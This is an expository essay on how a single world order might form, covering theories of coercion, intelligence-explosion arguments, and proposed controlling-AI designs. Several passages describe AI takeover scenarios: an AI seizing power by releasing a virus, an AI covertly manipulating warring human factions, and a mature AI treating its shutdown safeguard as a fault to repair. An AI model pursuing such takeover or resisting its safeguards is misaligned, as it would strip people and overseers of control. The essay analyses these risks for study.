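# Coercive and non-coercive paths to a singleton: a controlling AI or synchronised human enhancement

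## What a singleton is, and what makes a path to one coercive

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The opposite is a multipolar world, which has several independent powers at the top, like today's world of states. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it is more likely true than false.

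A world of many powers could become a world with one in very different ways. A controlling AI, meaning an AI system that itself enforces the rules of the world order, might impose a single order on everyone. Human intelligence might instead rise everywhere at about the same pace, and people might then unite without being forced to. States could also combine consent with force by agreeing on common terms and leaving AI systems to enforce them. The AI path seems coercive and the enhancement path does not, but whether either impression is correct depends on what coercion is, which philosophers still dispute.

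A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Cognitive enhancement means raising human intelligence by genetic, medical or neurotechnological means. It is synchronised when it spreads so evenly that no group gains a lead large enough to dominate the others.

### One agency, many possible forms

Bostrom defines a singleton as having at least the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

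His examples have little in common beyond these powers. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone else to endanger or obstruct. Bostrom also counts a "transcending upload" that takes over the world. Such an upload is a biological mind that has been moved into a computer and enhanced there until it became superintelligent.

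Other examples have no ruler. All sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. This example is closest to the hoped-for result of raising intelligence everywhere. He also imagines a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow the code and can monitor one another well enough, an outsider does better by adopting it, whatever he thinks of its content, and it can spread to everyone. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, the result is a singleton.

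A singleton formed by convergence of values fits the definition somewhat awkwardly. People who merely agree are an odd sort of agency, and they seem able to prevent threats only because nobody wants to pose one. If a minority later changed its mind, the order would need a way to stop them, or it would cease to be a singleton.

Bostrom treats a world government as one of many types of singleton. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A superintelligent machine might guarantee security and a few other background conditions while remaining almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and meddlesome as large human bureaucracies, though he grants that some would be.

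### What one agency could solve, and what it could ruin

According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which many parties acting independently produce a result that a single decision-maker could have avoided. Arms races are the clearest example. They can end in enormous destruction or extinction, and they are expensive even when no war follows. A race to colonise space is a more distant example. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, colonisers racing each other would use up the resources of the cosmos. Competition might also push evolution towards traits that nobody would choose, and a singleton could change which traits evolution favours.

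Extreme inequality is the most awkward item on Bostrom's list. A single state, elite or individual might gain a decisive technological advantage, for example through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of resources. Bostrom notes that the winner might form a singleton this way, and argues that a singleton created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. Since the danger is partly that the wrong kind of singleton will form, an argument for creating a singleton is of little use unless it specifies which kind.

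Bostrom's reasons for fearing a singleton also follow from its unity. If a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation does. In a divided world, other forces limit the damage from a failed state: competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, its people emigrate, foreign technology seeps in, and the example of better-run societies encourages reformers. A singleton has no outside societies to provide these checks. A good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within itself, but they would stay varied only as long as it protected that variety. Bostrom also lists the burden of extra layers of administration, and the risk that someone tries to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power.

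### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern work on coercion starts from an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, P coerces Q when all of the following hold:

1. P aims to stop Q from choosing some action.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to the action with a consequence that makes it less desirable to Q than refraining.
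4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q refrains.
6. Q refrains partly to make that consequence less likely.

This fits a robbery well but a singleton less well, because it leaves out plain force. Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisonment, which determines what happens to a person's body, from volitional coercion, which works through the person's choice. Nozick dealt only with the volitional kind, and he also required communication and success. If a superintelligent machine of Bostrom's undetectable sort silently disabled every weapon that might threaten it, it would communicate nothing, and so on Nozick's conditions it would coerce nobody.

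Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, focuses on the coercer and defines coercion as the use of an ability to enforce decisions about what others will do, typified by force, violence and threats of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, this lets one call a standing system such as the criminal law coercive without naming the particular acts it prevented. A singleton that can stop any internal challenge has this ability, so Anderson's approach suits the subject better than Nozick's.

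Threats still need to be distinguished from offers, and most of the debate has been about how to do this. A robber and a salesman can both say "Do this or I will do that." The usual answer is that refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than some baseline, while refusing an offer does not. A robber hurts people who refuse, and people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt. If someone turns down a holiday from a salesman, they just go without it.

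Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In Nozick's hard case, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, which correctly makes the proposal to the slave a threat. Extending that rule to every case gives absurd results, because customers would prefer a baseline on which electricity is free, and a company that cut off non-payers would then be coercing them. The past is also an unreliable baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout from an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a less attractive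 offer.

Some philosophers conclude that the baseline has to be moral. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard statement of this view, held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, and that it coerces only if he has no reasonable choice but to give in. Others want to define coercion without moral terms, because a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone even when the officer is acting legitimately.

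The non-moral usage is probably better for judging world orders. If coercion had to be wrongful, supporters of a benevolent controlling AI could call it non-coercive simply because they approved of it, and the dispute would be about the word. It is clearer to ask first whether anyone submitted because of force or threats, and then whether that was justified. In this sense, a path is coercive if some parties submit for those reasons, and consent-based if the parties join without force or threats, whatever enforcement follows. One drawback, which Kiener notes, is that defenders of this usage often admit they need a further value judgement to explain when pressure makes consent invalid.

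### Join or be left behind

Suppose a group of states gains a large technological lead and invites everyone else to join a common order. Members share the benefits, and those who decline get nothing. Is this coercion, even though no one has threatened force?

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (1999) that states may voluntarily join ordinary international institutions while fully expecting to be worse off than under the old status quo. They join because the beneficiaries have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still gain from the arrangement if the losers stayed out. Gruber's book *Ruling the World* applied the idea to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the North American trade agreement.

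Whether an invitation to join the leading group's order is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. Suppose a state's position is worth 10 to it before the order forms, 4 if it stays outside afterwards, and 7 if it joins. The state will join because 7 is more than 4, but it will be 3 worse off than before. If the baseline is the old status quo, the prospect of being left with 4 looks like a threat. If the baseline is a world in which the group goes ahead anyway, the state would have had 4 regardless, and the invitation is a generous offer. Applying a moral baseline requires first settling whether outsiders are entitled to a share of the technology, or to protection from a power they cannot match.

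The philosopher David Zimmerman suggested a more useful test, which compares the offer with the position the person would have reached without the offerer's interference. In his example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a pittance that is enough to live on, while preventing anyone from building a boat. In the numerical example above, the offer of 7 is coercive if the outsider could have built its own technology and reached 8, but the leading group sabotaged the attempt. (The encyclopedia's author thinks the coercion lies in blocking the boats rather than in the offer, but this difference doesn't affect which scenarios count as coercive.) Bostrom remarks that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. By Zimmerman's test, an agency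 that did this would be acting coercively, but one that merely declined to share its technology would not.

The test works less well for weapons. A state that borders an army it can no longer resist is worse off even if no one sabotaged its laboratories. Joan McGregor's account of coercion handles this case better because it is based on bargaining power. On her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when the weaker party depends on it and it takes advantage of its influence over whether some serious evil happens. But many ordinary hard bargains would then count as coercive too.

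Real proposals tend to mix threats and offers. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes a 2024 plan by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority, "the stick", and offer the benefits of AI, "the carrot", to countries that support it. The coalition's adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", because they would receive the benefits and not have to "fight a superior foe". A dominant coalition is not yet a singleton, but a path to one could combine threat and reward in the same way. Philosophers call a proposal that rewards acceptance and punishes refusal a "throffer", and on the standard analysis it counts as a threat, since refusal leaves the recipient worse off than normal. Whether Amodei's plan fits that description depends largely on whether the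 coalition would attack those who refuse or only be able to. Tegmark, who criticises the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, notes that Amodei calls it an "entente" while others privately call it "hegemony".

International law defines coercion more sharply than philosophy does, though where it draws the line is arguable. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one party procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. This rule is recent, as Rasmussen (2025) describes in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*. Before the First World War, coerced peace treaties bound the losers, and lawyers thought this necessary because a victor who could not rely on a treaty would have no reason to stop fighting. When states negotiated the Convention in 1968 and 1969, the Soviet bloc and the Global South wanted "force" to include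 economic and political pressure. The industrialised democracies largely opposed this, and its supporters got only a non-binding declaration. Article 52 would therefore not invalidate an order that states joined for fear of economic exclusion, or one that followed from force the Security Council had authorised.

### How an order forms and how it lasts

All of this concerns how parties join an order. Even if they all consent, the order may later rely on force to keep going. Thomas Hobbes went further and argued that agreements work only if force backs them, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will follow, and "the bonds of words are too weak" to hold people to their promises.

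Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* argues that Immanuel Kant's ideal was a world federation with coercive powers, but that he denied anyone had a right to force states to join it. On this reading, individuals who live without law may compel one another to enter a state, since even a bad legal order is better than none. States, however, already have laws of their own. Forcing them into a federation could destroy rights that their citizens enjoy. It would also override those citizens' authority to make their own laws, even if republics were forcing a despotism to join, because people who want to be rid of their ruler may not want to live on the republics' terms.

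Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now, not on whether it began in violence. Kant himself conceded that civil societies usually began that way. Fang argues that the danger lies in the established world state, whose rulers, without outside competition, have no pressing reason to leave people the freedom on which commerce and public debate depend, and whose affairs are too remote for ordinary people to care about. This is close to Bostrom's worry about the absence of rivals. Kleingeld and Fang disagree about Kant, but their points about world orders are compatible, because an order can be wrong in how it came about, in how it rules, or both.

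Crossing the two questions gives four cells, into which Bostrom's examples fall unevenly.

| | Maintenance by force | Maintenance by shared motives |
|---|---|---|
| **Formation by force** | World dictatorship; transcending upload that achieves world domination; superintelligent machine that one party imposes | None of Bostrom's examples; a conqueror who then altered his subjects' motives would belong here |
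| **Formation by consent** | Democratic world republic; self-enforcing moral code; superintelligent machine that all parties agree to install | Convergence of values |

Several placements are open to dispute. The superintelligent machine appears twice because Bostrom describes it without specifying its origin. A republic could begin with conquest, and voters could elect a dictator. The moral code is the most doubtful entry because its early adopters join freely, but late ones face something very like "join or be left behind". The only sanction holding them to it may be worse treatment by everyone else.

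The cell without an example shows that coercion can produce shared motives. Bostrom lists mind-control technologies among the things that might help a singleton to form. A regime that used them, or that compelled people to undergo moral enhancement (a biological change to their motives meant to make them behave better towards others), would afterwards need very little force because its subjects would agree with it. Someone who looked only at the resulting order might mistake it for a convergence of values.

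Consent-based paths can also end in coercive orders, and the definition of a singleton makes this fairly likely. The first of Bostrom's powers is the ability to prevent internal threats to supremacy, and a member that wants to leave and govern itself is such a threat. States might join a world republic freely, and their citizens' grandchildren might find secession impossible. John Locke argued more generally that people who give a ruler absolute power have disarmed themselves and armed him, and that one man who commands a hundred thousand is more dangerous than a hundred thousand separate men. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might be perpetually stable. Even an order based on a true convergence of values could become coercive, because later generations may not share those values, and the order lasts without force only while people continue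 to agree.

### Questions for any scenario

Four questions bring most of these distinctions to bear on a particular proposal.

1. Who decides? A government may consent for a population that would have refused, and the builders of an AI may fix its rules before anyone else knows that there is a choice. Kant's objection to forced federation rested on the authority of citizens, so the signatures of governments alone don't answer it.

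2. Who can refuse? A right to decline is worth little to a party that cannot survive outside, or that the others are keeping from building an alternative. With enhancement, the question reaches individuals as well as states, and some of them (a child whose parents chose its genes, for instance) never had the option.

3. What happens to those who refuse? They might keep what they had, lose access to new benefits, find their own efforts blocked, or face armed force. Somewhere along that range an offer turns into a threat. A scenario that simply assumes everyone agrees has left the question unanswered.

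4. Can the order be undone, and by whom? A voting procedure for dissolving it counts for something only if the enforcing agency would obey the result. The answer also has to cover people whose wish to leave the order itself has removed.

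## Whether one AI could gain control of the world order

The coercive path starts with an AI project, run by a company or a state, that gets ahead of the others. A small lead would not be enough to control the world, but AI might speed up its own development, and the lead could then become enormous before anyone else could respond. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

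In outline, the argument goes:

1. One project takes the lead in AI.
2. Its AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement.
3. The lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Whoever holds the advantage uses it to stop rivals from catching up, and so forms a singleton.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. According to an entry on the term by the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's situation. For example, a technology that could have allowed its holder to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

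Each step toward control could fail. Somebody is always ahead, but this matters only if others can't copy the leader's work right away. AI can speed up its own improvement only if it gets better at the research at least as fast as the research gets harder. The lead becomes decisive only if the AI's capabilities produce weapons, money, control of infrastructure or other real-world power before rivals react. Finally, whoever holds the advantage must want to use it and be willing to take the risk.

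History offers only rough parallels. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world just after 1945 by using its few atom bombs on Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are a closer parallel, since in each case a few hundred men with superior technology brought down a large empire. However, much of their success was due to disease and a great many local allies.

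### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose project A is six months ahead of project B and both improve along the same curve. If capability doubles every d months, A is 2^(6/d) times as capable as B.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | A's capability as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 13 | about 8,000 |
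| 1 week | 26 | about 67 million |

The two-week figure also appears in a speculative extrapolation from economic history. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Bostrom notes that another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, but he puts little weight on the pattern.

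How large a productivity lead must be to be decisive depends on the size of the group that has it. In the discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. A state that already produces a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its productivity relative to everyone else's to match their combined output. A six-month lead would put the team 1,000 times ahead if capability doubled every 18 days, and would put the state three times ahead if capability doubled about every four months.

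These figures are based on the assumption that capability turns directly into output, which favours the leader. But the leader may not need to match everyone else's output. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it might be enough to overpower the main armies, or to steal wealth faster than the rest of the world creates it.

If project A is six months ahead of project B and capability doubles every six months, A stays twice as capable as B. A's relative lead grows if progress speeds up and A speeds up first. Suppose each project doubles its capability every twelve months until its AI can take over the research, and every two weeks after that. When A reaches this point, it is 1.4 times as capable as B. Six months later, when B reaches it, A is about 8,000 times as capable. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time only to three months, A's advantage grows from 1.4 times to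 4 times over the same period.

Whether the pace would change that much depends on how hard further improvement is. Bostrom expresses the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose that once AI does the design work, this effort rises in proportion to the AI's capability. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to capability, the two cancel out and growth is linear. A might then be at 3 when B is at 2, and later at 11 when B is at 10, so the lead will matter less and less.

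If recalcitrance instead falls as capability rises, capability approaches infinity at a fixed date. On the simplest curve of this kind, with that date 24 months after A starts, A is 1.5 times as capable as B at month 12, twice as capable at month 18 and seven times as capable at month 23. A becomes 1,000 times as capable as B only in the last four or five hours, by which time A's own capability has grown about 4,000-fold. Real growth would stop at some finite limit, so even on a runaway curve, a six-month lead becomes overwhelming only if that limit is very high.

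The example so far assumes that B makes every advance itself. If B can copy A's advances after one month, the effective gap is one month, and even with two-week doublings A is only four or five times ahead. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a condensed version of an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, warns that other actors could steal an advanced AI's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A successful theft would eliminate the gap in AI, at least until the leader's next advance, though the thief would still need enough computers to run the stolen system.

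Hanson thinks copying of this kind has become more important over time. In blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he lists factors that affect how far one competitor can outdo the rest. The gap narrows when competitors leak information, share technical standards, depend on one another for supplies or own shares in one another. He observes that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the first farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He attributes the smaller advantage mainly to information leaking more easily.

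His opponent in that debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that sharing might not be enough. He distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth one, nobody can take everything even if nobody shares. On a steep one, somebody will pull ahead and dominate unless the participants share. On one with cliffs, whoever makes the next discovery will have the option of taking over even if the participants share everything they know. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. Hanson found this hard to believe because it required an AI to grow much faster than any earlier trend suggested, in much less time than one team usually leads another by or than others need to react.

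### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against such growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that we have good reason to expect them to improve themselves quickly until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, he notes, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He argues that much faster growth, sustained for long enough, is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also warns against extrapolating from past growth. A 1960 model predicted an infinite human population by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

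Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept up with Moore's law, roughly a doubling every two years, only by putting vastly more money and labour into research. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

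Bottlenecks and physical limits would slow progress further. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Hardware needs mines, factories and power, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

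Thorstad then examines two arguments for an intelligence explosion and finds them too weak to overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before the easy discoveries had been used up, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

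In Bostrom's more specific model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Growth accelerates this way because Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on the supposition that capability has doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, under constant design effort. But design effort was not constant, and more transistors did not bring proportionately more intelligence. Both facts suggest that recalcitrance has risen.

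Thorstad's figure for chips, an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity over about 21 doublings, means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If AI did the research, and each doubling raised its research output by more than 14 percent, the doublings would come faster and faster despite the diminishing returns. People could supply extra effort by copying the AI onto as many computers as they have. Thorstad could answer that doubling the transistors might improve an AI's research by less than 14 percent, and that the copies would still have to wait for experiments and chip factories. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, since it depends on how much research output rises with each doubling.

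The evidence from chess is also weaker than it looks. Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders of an explosion to name a measure that shows exponential gains, and the odds of winning are one. Neither Elo nor the odds of winning measures how much power over the world a better player would have, so both sides need a measure closer to what they are arguing about.

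Even with bottlenecks, a project could gain a considerable lead. If its research ran ten times faster for six months, it would make five years of progress at the old pace. Even without a singularity, a state that was suddenly five years ahead in every military technology would frighten its neighbours. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended the general point in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a week plausible for an AI's rapid self-improvement but says his core argument would still hold if it took two years.

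Thorstad's objections are strong against the claim that an AI could go from unremarkable to unstoppable within days. They are much weaker against the claim that progress could speed up several-fold, which could be enough for a large state with a head start to dominate but probably not for a small company. He is right that it is harder to show that one party would end up dominant without an intelligence explosion. Christiano went further and said that, short of very rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional in this respect.

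Evidence from AI developers is informative only when interpreted within this framework. The amount of research work AI does is only indirect evidence of whether AI can speed up its own improvement, because an AI might write a lot of code without speeding up the hard part of the research. The better measure is whether capability is doubling in less time, after allowing for any extra money and hardware. The gap between the leading developers helps show whether any of them has a lead worth extending. It means little without the doubling time, because a six-month lead can make A 1.2 times or 8,000 times as capable as B. Public release dates may also be misleading, because a developer that wanted to dominate would have good reason to keep its best system private.

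### Whether an attempt would mean war

Rivals might act before anyone knew how fast the growth would be. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly. A country that hears its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the programme. The enemy can use the weapons first or let its advantage lapse and accept a cold war. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union in 1947, but the United States declined.

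Hanson raised a related fear in 2008 in "Total Tech Wars", a post in his debate with Yudkowsky. Every new technology benefits some people more than others, so people can describe any new technology as a contest. If a group believes that the other side wants total victory and that one side's gain is always the other's loss, it will refuse to cooperate, suppress dissent and devote all its resources to winning. Other groups then have to do the same, which makes total war a self-fulfilling prophecy. Hanson thought that careless talk about winner-take-all technologies could help start such a war. He added that governments have a long record of wasting money on technology races because they overestimate both the benefit of being first and the harm of coming second.

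Hanson wanted developers to seek profit within a system of peace and property, and to depend on one another because they expected others to do the same. He accepted that a group which suddenly made the last breakthrough in copying human brains into computers could gain enormous wealth, and could turn it into overwhelming military power if it believed it was at war. But he saw nothing in the technology itself that would make this happen.

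Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Singletons Rule OK". He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a local actor the option of becoming a singleton, and he argued that this is a fact about the technology, not a moral stance. Someone with the option might decline it, or might take it without shooting or starving anybody. He argued that an AI with no concern for people would take over, because it would gain far more from having everything than from trade, so he wanted the first AI with that option to be benevolent.

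Yudkowsky was also more pessimistic than Hanson about a world without a singleton. Like Bostrom, he expected rival powers to waste vast resources on defence and a race for space, and he thought the future would then belong to whoever copied itself fastest. He also thought no one would be able to stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a distant star system. He concluded that any satisfactory future needs some stable global rules, even if a singleton isn't the only way to get them. If AI had no cliffs, he would try for a constitution that human minds running on computers could control by majority vote.

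A commenter on the post suggested that a hundred concerned neighbours could deal with the sadist without a singleton by threatening him together. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, answered that punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, so beings shaped by competition to reproduce would not do it. He added that neighbours who did enforce a shared moral code would themselves form a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

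Shulman also argued in the comments that if we are uncertain about morality, we should prefer the outcome that we can reverse. A singleton can dissolve itself, but nobody can recall a wave of replicators already spreading through space. This is a good reason to prefer a singleton, but only if its rulers or programming would allow it to dissolve itself.

Hanson agreed that we might want a singleton if we could choose its kind, and said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions about AI. But he worried about the war it might take to create one. He said that if a project tells the world its AI will take over, this sounds like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky objected that he was writing a computer program, cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket, and had not stabbed anyone. Hanson replied that a person who steps on an ant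 may not think of it as war, but could be in serious trouble if he announces his plan first and has badly underestimated the ant.

Hanson makes the stronger case in this exchange on the point that matters most for coercion. Outsiders' actions will depend on what they think the project intends and whether they can still stop it. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson noted that if an AI took two years to become dominant and the world noticed after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Another commenter asked what the project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless it changed the AI's goals.

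If an AI rises to power quickly, there is little time for a war, but also little time for anyone to consent. A slower rise gives others time to attack or to negotiate, for instance on the binding agreements with continuous monitoring that Yudkowsky mentioned.

### Control by an AI and control with an AI

"An AI gains control of the world order" can mean either that the AI itself ends up making the decisions, whatever its builders wanted, or that a state or company makes them using the AI. The argument up to the point of decisive strategic advantage is much the same in both cases, but who holds the advantage differs, and so do the ways to stop them.

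To take control itself, an AI needs goals that its builders can't correct and some way to act on the world. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews a book that describes one way this might happen, in which a superintelligence releases a virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The book claims only that the most intelligent party around would find some way that nobody had thought of, not that it would choose this plan. The reviewer finds this plausible and compares it to the advantage that parents have over their children. But parents also start with the house, the money and physical strength, so the comparison assumes part of what it is meant to support.

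People who use AI to take control already have an army or a treasury, and need the AI to obey them. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must therefore win. Shulman expected states to take over from companies, because no American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a technology in private hands. He suggested that a state with a lead in digital workers could staff its project with nationalists or ideologues who monitored one another, disarm the world's dictatorships, and solve problems of global coordination. Christiano similarly thought a dominant AI company was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to conquer anyone.

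Shulman also noticed that ordinary people can keep their wealth in a world of digital workers only if those workers are controllable, and that if they are, someone can use them to build a global singleton. Research that makes AI obedient makes an AI less likely to seize power, but more useful to a person who wants to seize it.

When a commenter invoked Lord Acton's dictum that absolute power corrupts, Yudkowsky replied that the dictum is about humans and that an AI need not share their tendency to be corrupted. That may be so, but it doesn't address the risk that the humans directing an AI will be corrupted. *Liberty by Design* responds to this risk by proposing that the United States keep its military dominance while strengthening the oversight that prevents its own government from abusing AI. These two aims conflict in a race, because every check on the government could also cause delay.

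Individuals and groups, as well as governments, might use a superintelligence to seize control. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale asks how long someone would need to control the superintelligence for any given route to domination. If a few hours are enough, a rogue employee could do it, and if a few days are enough, so could soldiers staging a coup. Pimpale also asks what materials the route requires, since nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and a cyberweapon needs only a computer. An attack that needed factories would give other people in the same country a chance to notice and refuse.

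The two cases can also merge. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI's takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or manipulating events behind the scenes. When the fighting ended, the AI would somehow be in charge. The winning side's leaders might believe until quite late that they had taken control with the AI's help, and those who surrendered would not know that they had accepted the AI's terms.

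## What a controlling AI would enforce, and what people under it would lose

If an AI became powerful enough to run the world order, people's lives would depend on what it enforced, however it had gained its lead. Most people who have proposed designs for such an AI wanted it to prevent war, murder or dangerous inventions and otherwise leave people alone. Their designs differ widely in whom the AI would stop and when, who would choose the rules, and whether anyone could switch it off.

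### Five designs

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a superintelligence called the Sysop, short for "system operator", that would act as the operating system of the whole Solar System. He started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in separate communities called polises. Yudkowsky doubted that such a world could last. If every community had its own AI and people kept founding new communities, somebody would eventually create an aggressor, which would take over everyone whose defences were too weak. If defences were perfect, no outsider could rescue captive minds from a sadist, a worry he raised again in his debate with Hanson. A Sysop running underneath all the communities would prevent both the conquest and the abuse.

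Otherwise people could do as they liked. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who hates interference could do anything with the matter he controls, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he would get an "illegal operation" error.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to halt a young AI. An AI that normally made 1,000 improvements to itself in a day would stop improving itself after 50,000 improvements that no programmer had reviewed, and shut down after 51,000. But a more mature AI would notice that its self-improvement had been switched off, and might see this as a fault to repair. Past that point, he thought, a safeguard works only if the AI agrees with the reason for it.

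A Sysop needs rules, and Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about where an AI should get them. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. The AI would extrapolate what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

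The procedure would weigh preferences by strength and clarity as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than steering everyone towards a particular future. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about fixing these weightings at the start, because people who wanted to abandon a rule of compromise would first have to reach a compromise about abandoning it. He meant the procedure as a starting point that could replace itself with something better, or shut itself down if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

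Other designs are meant to hold technology back. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Big Brother", or Singularity Steward, that would be smarter than people but would not improve itself. It would keep human life roughly as it is, with improvements such as less disease and hunger. It would mainly search surveillance data for people who were plotting against the established order or whose ideas might lead to dangerous technology. Goertzel suggested that it might even scan brains worldwide for murderous thoughts or thoughts about building self-modifying AI, and in extreme cases alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers.

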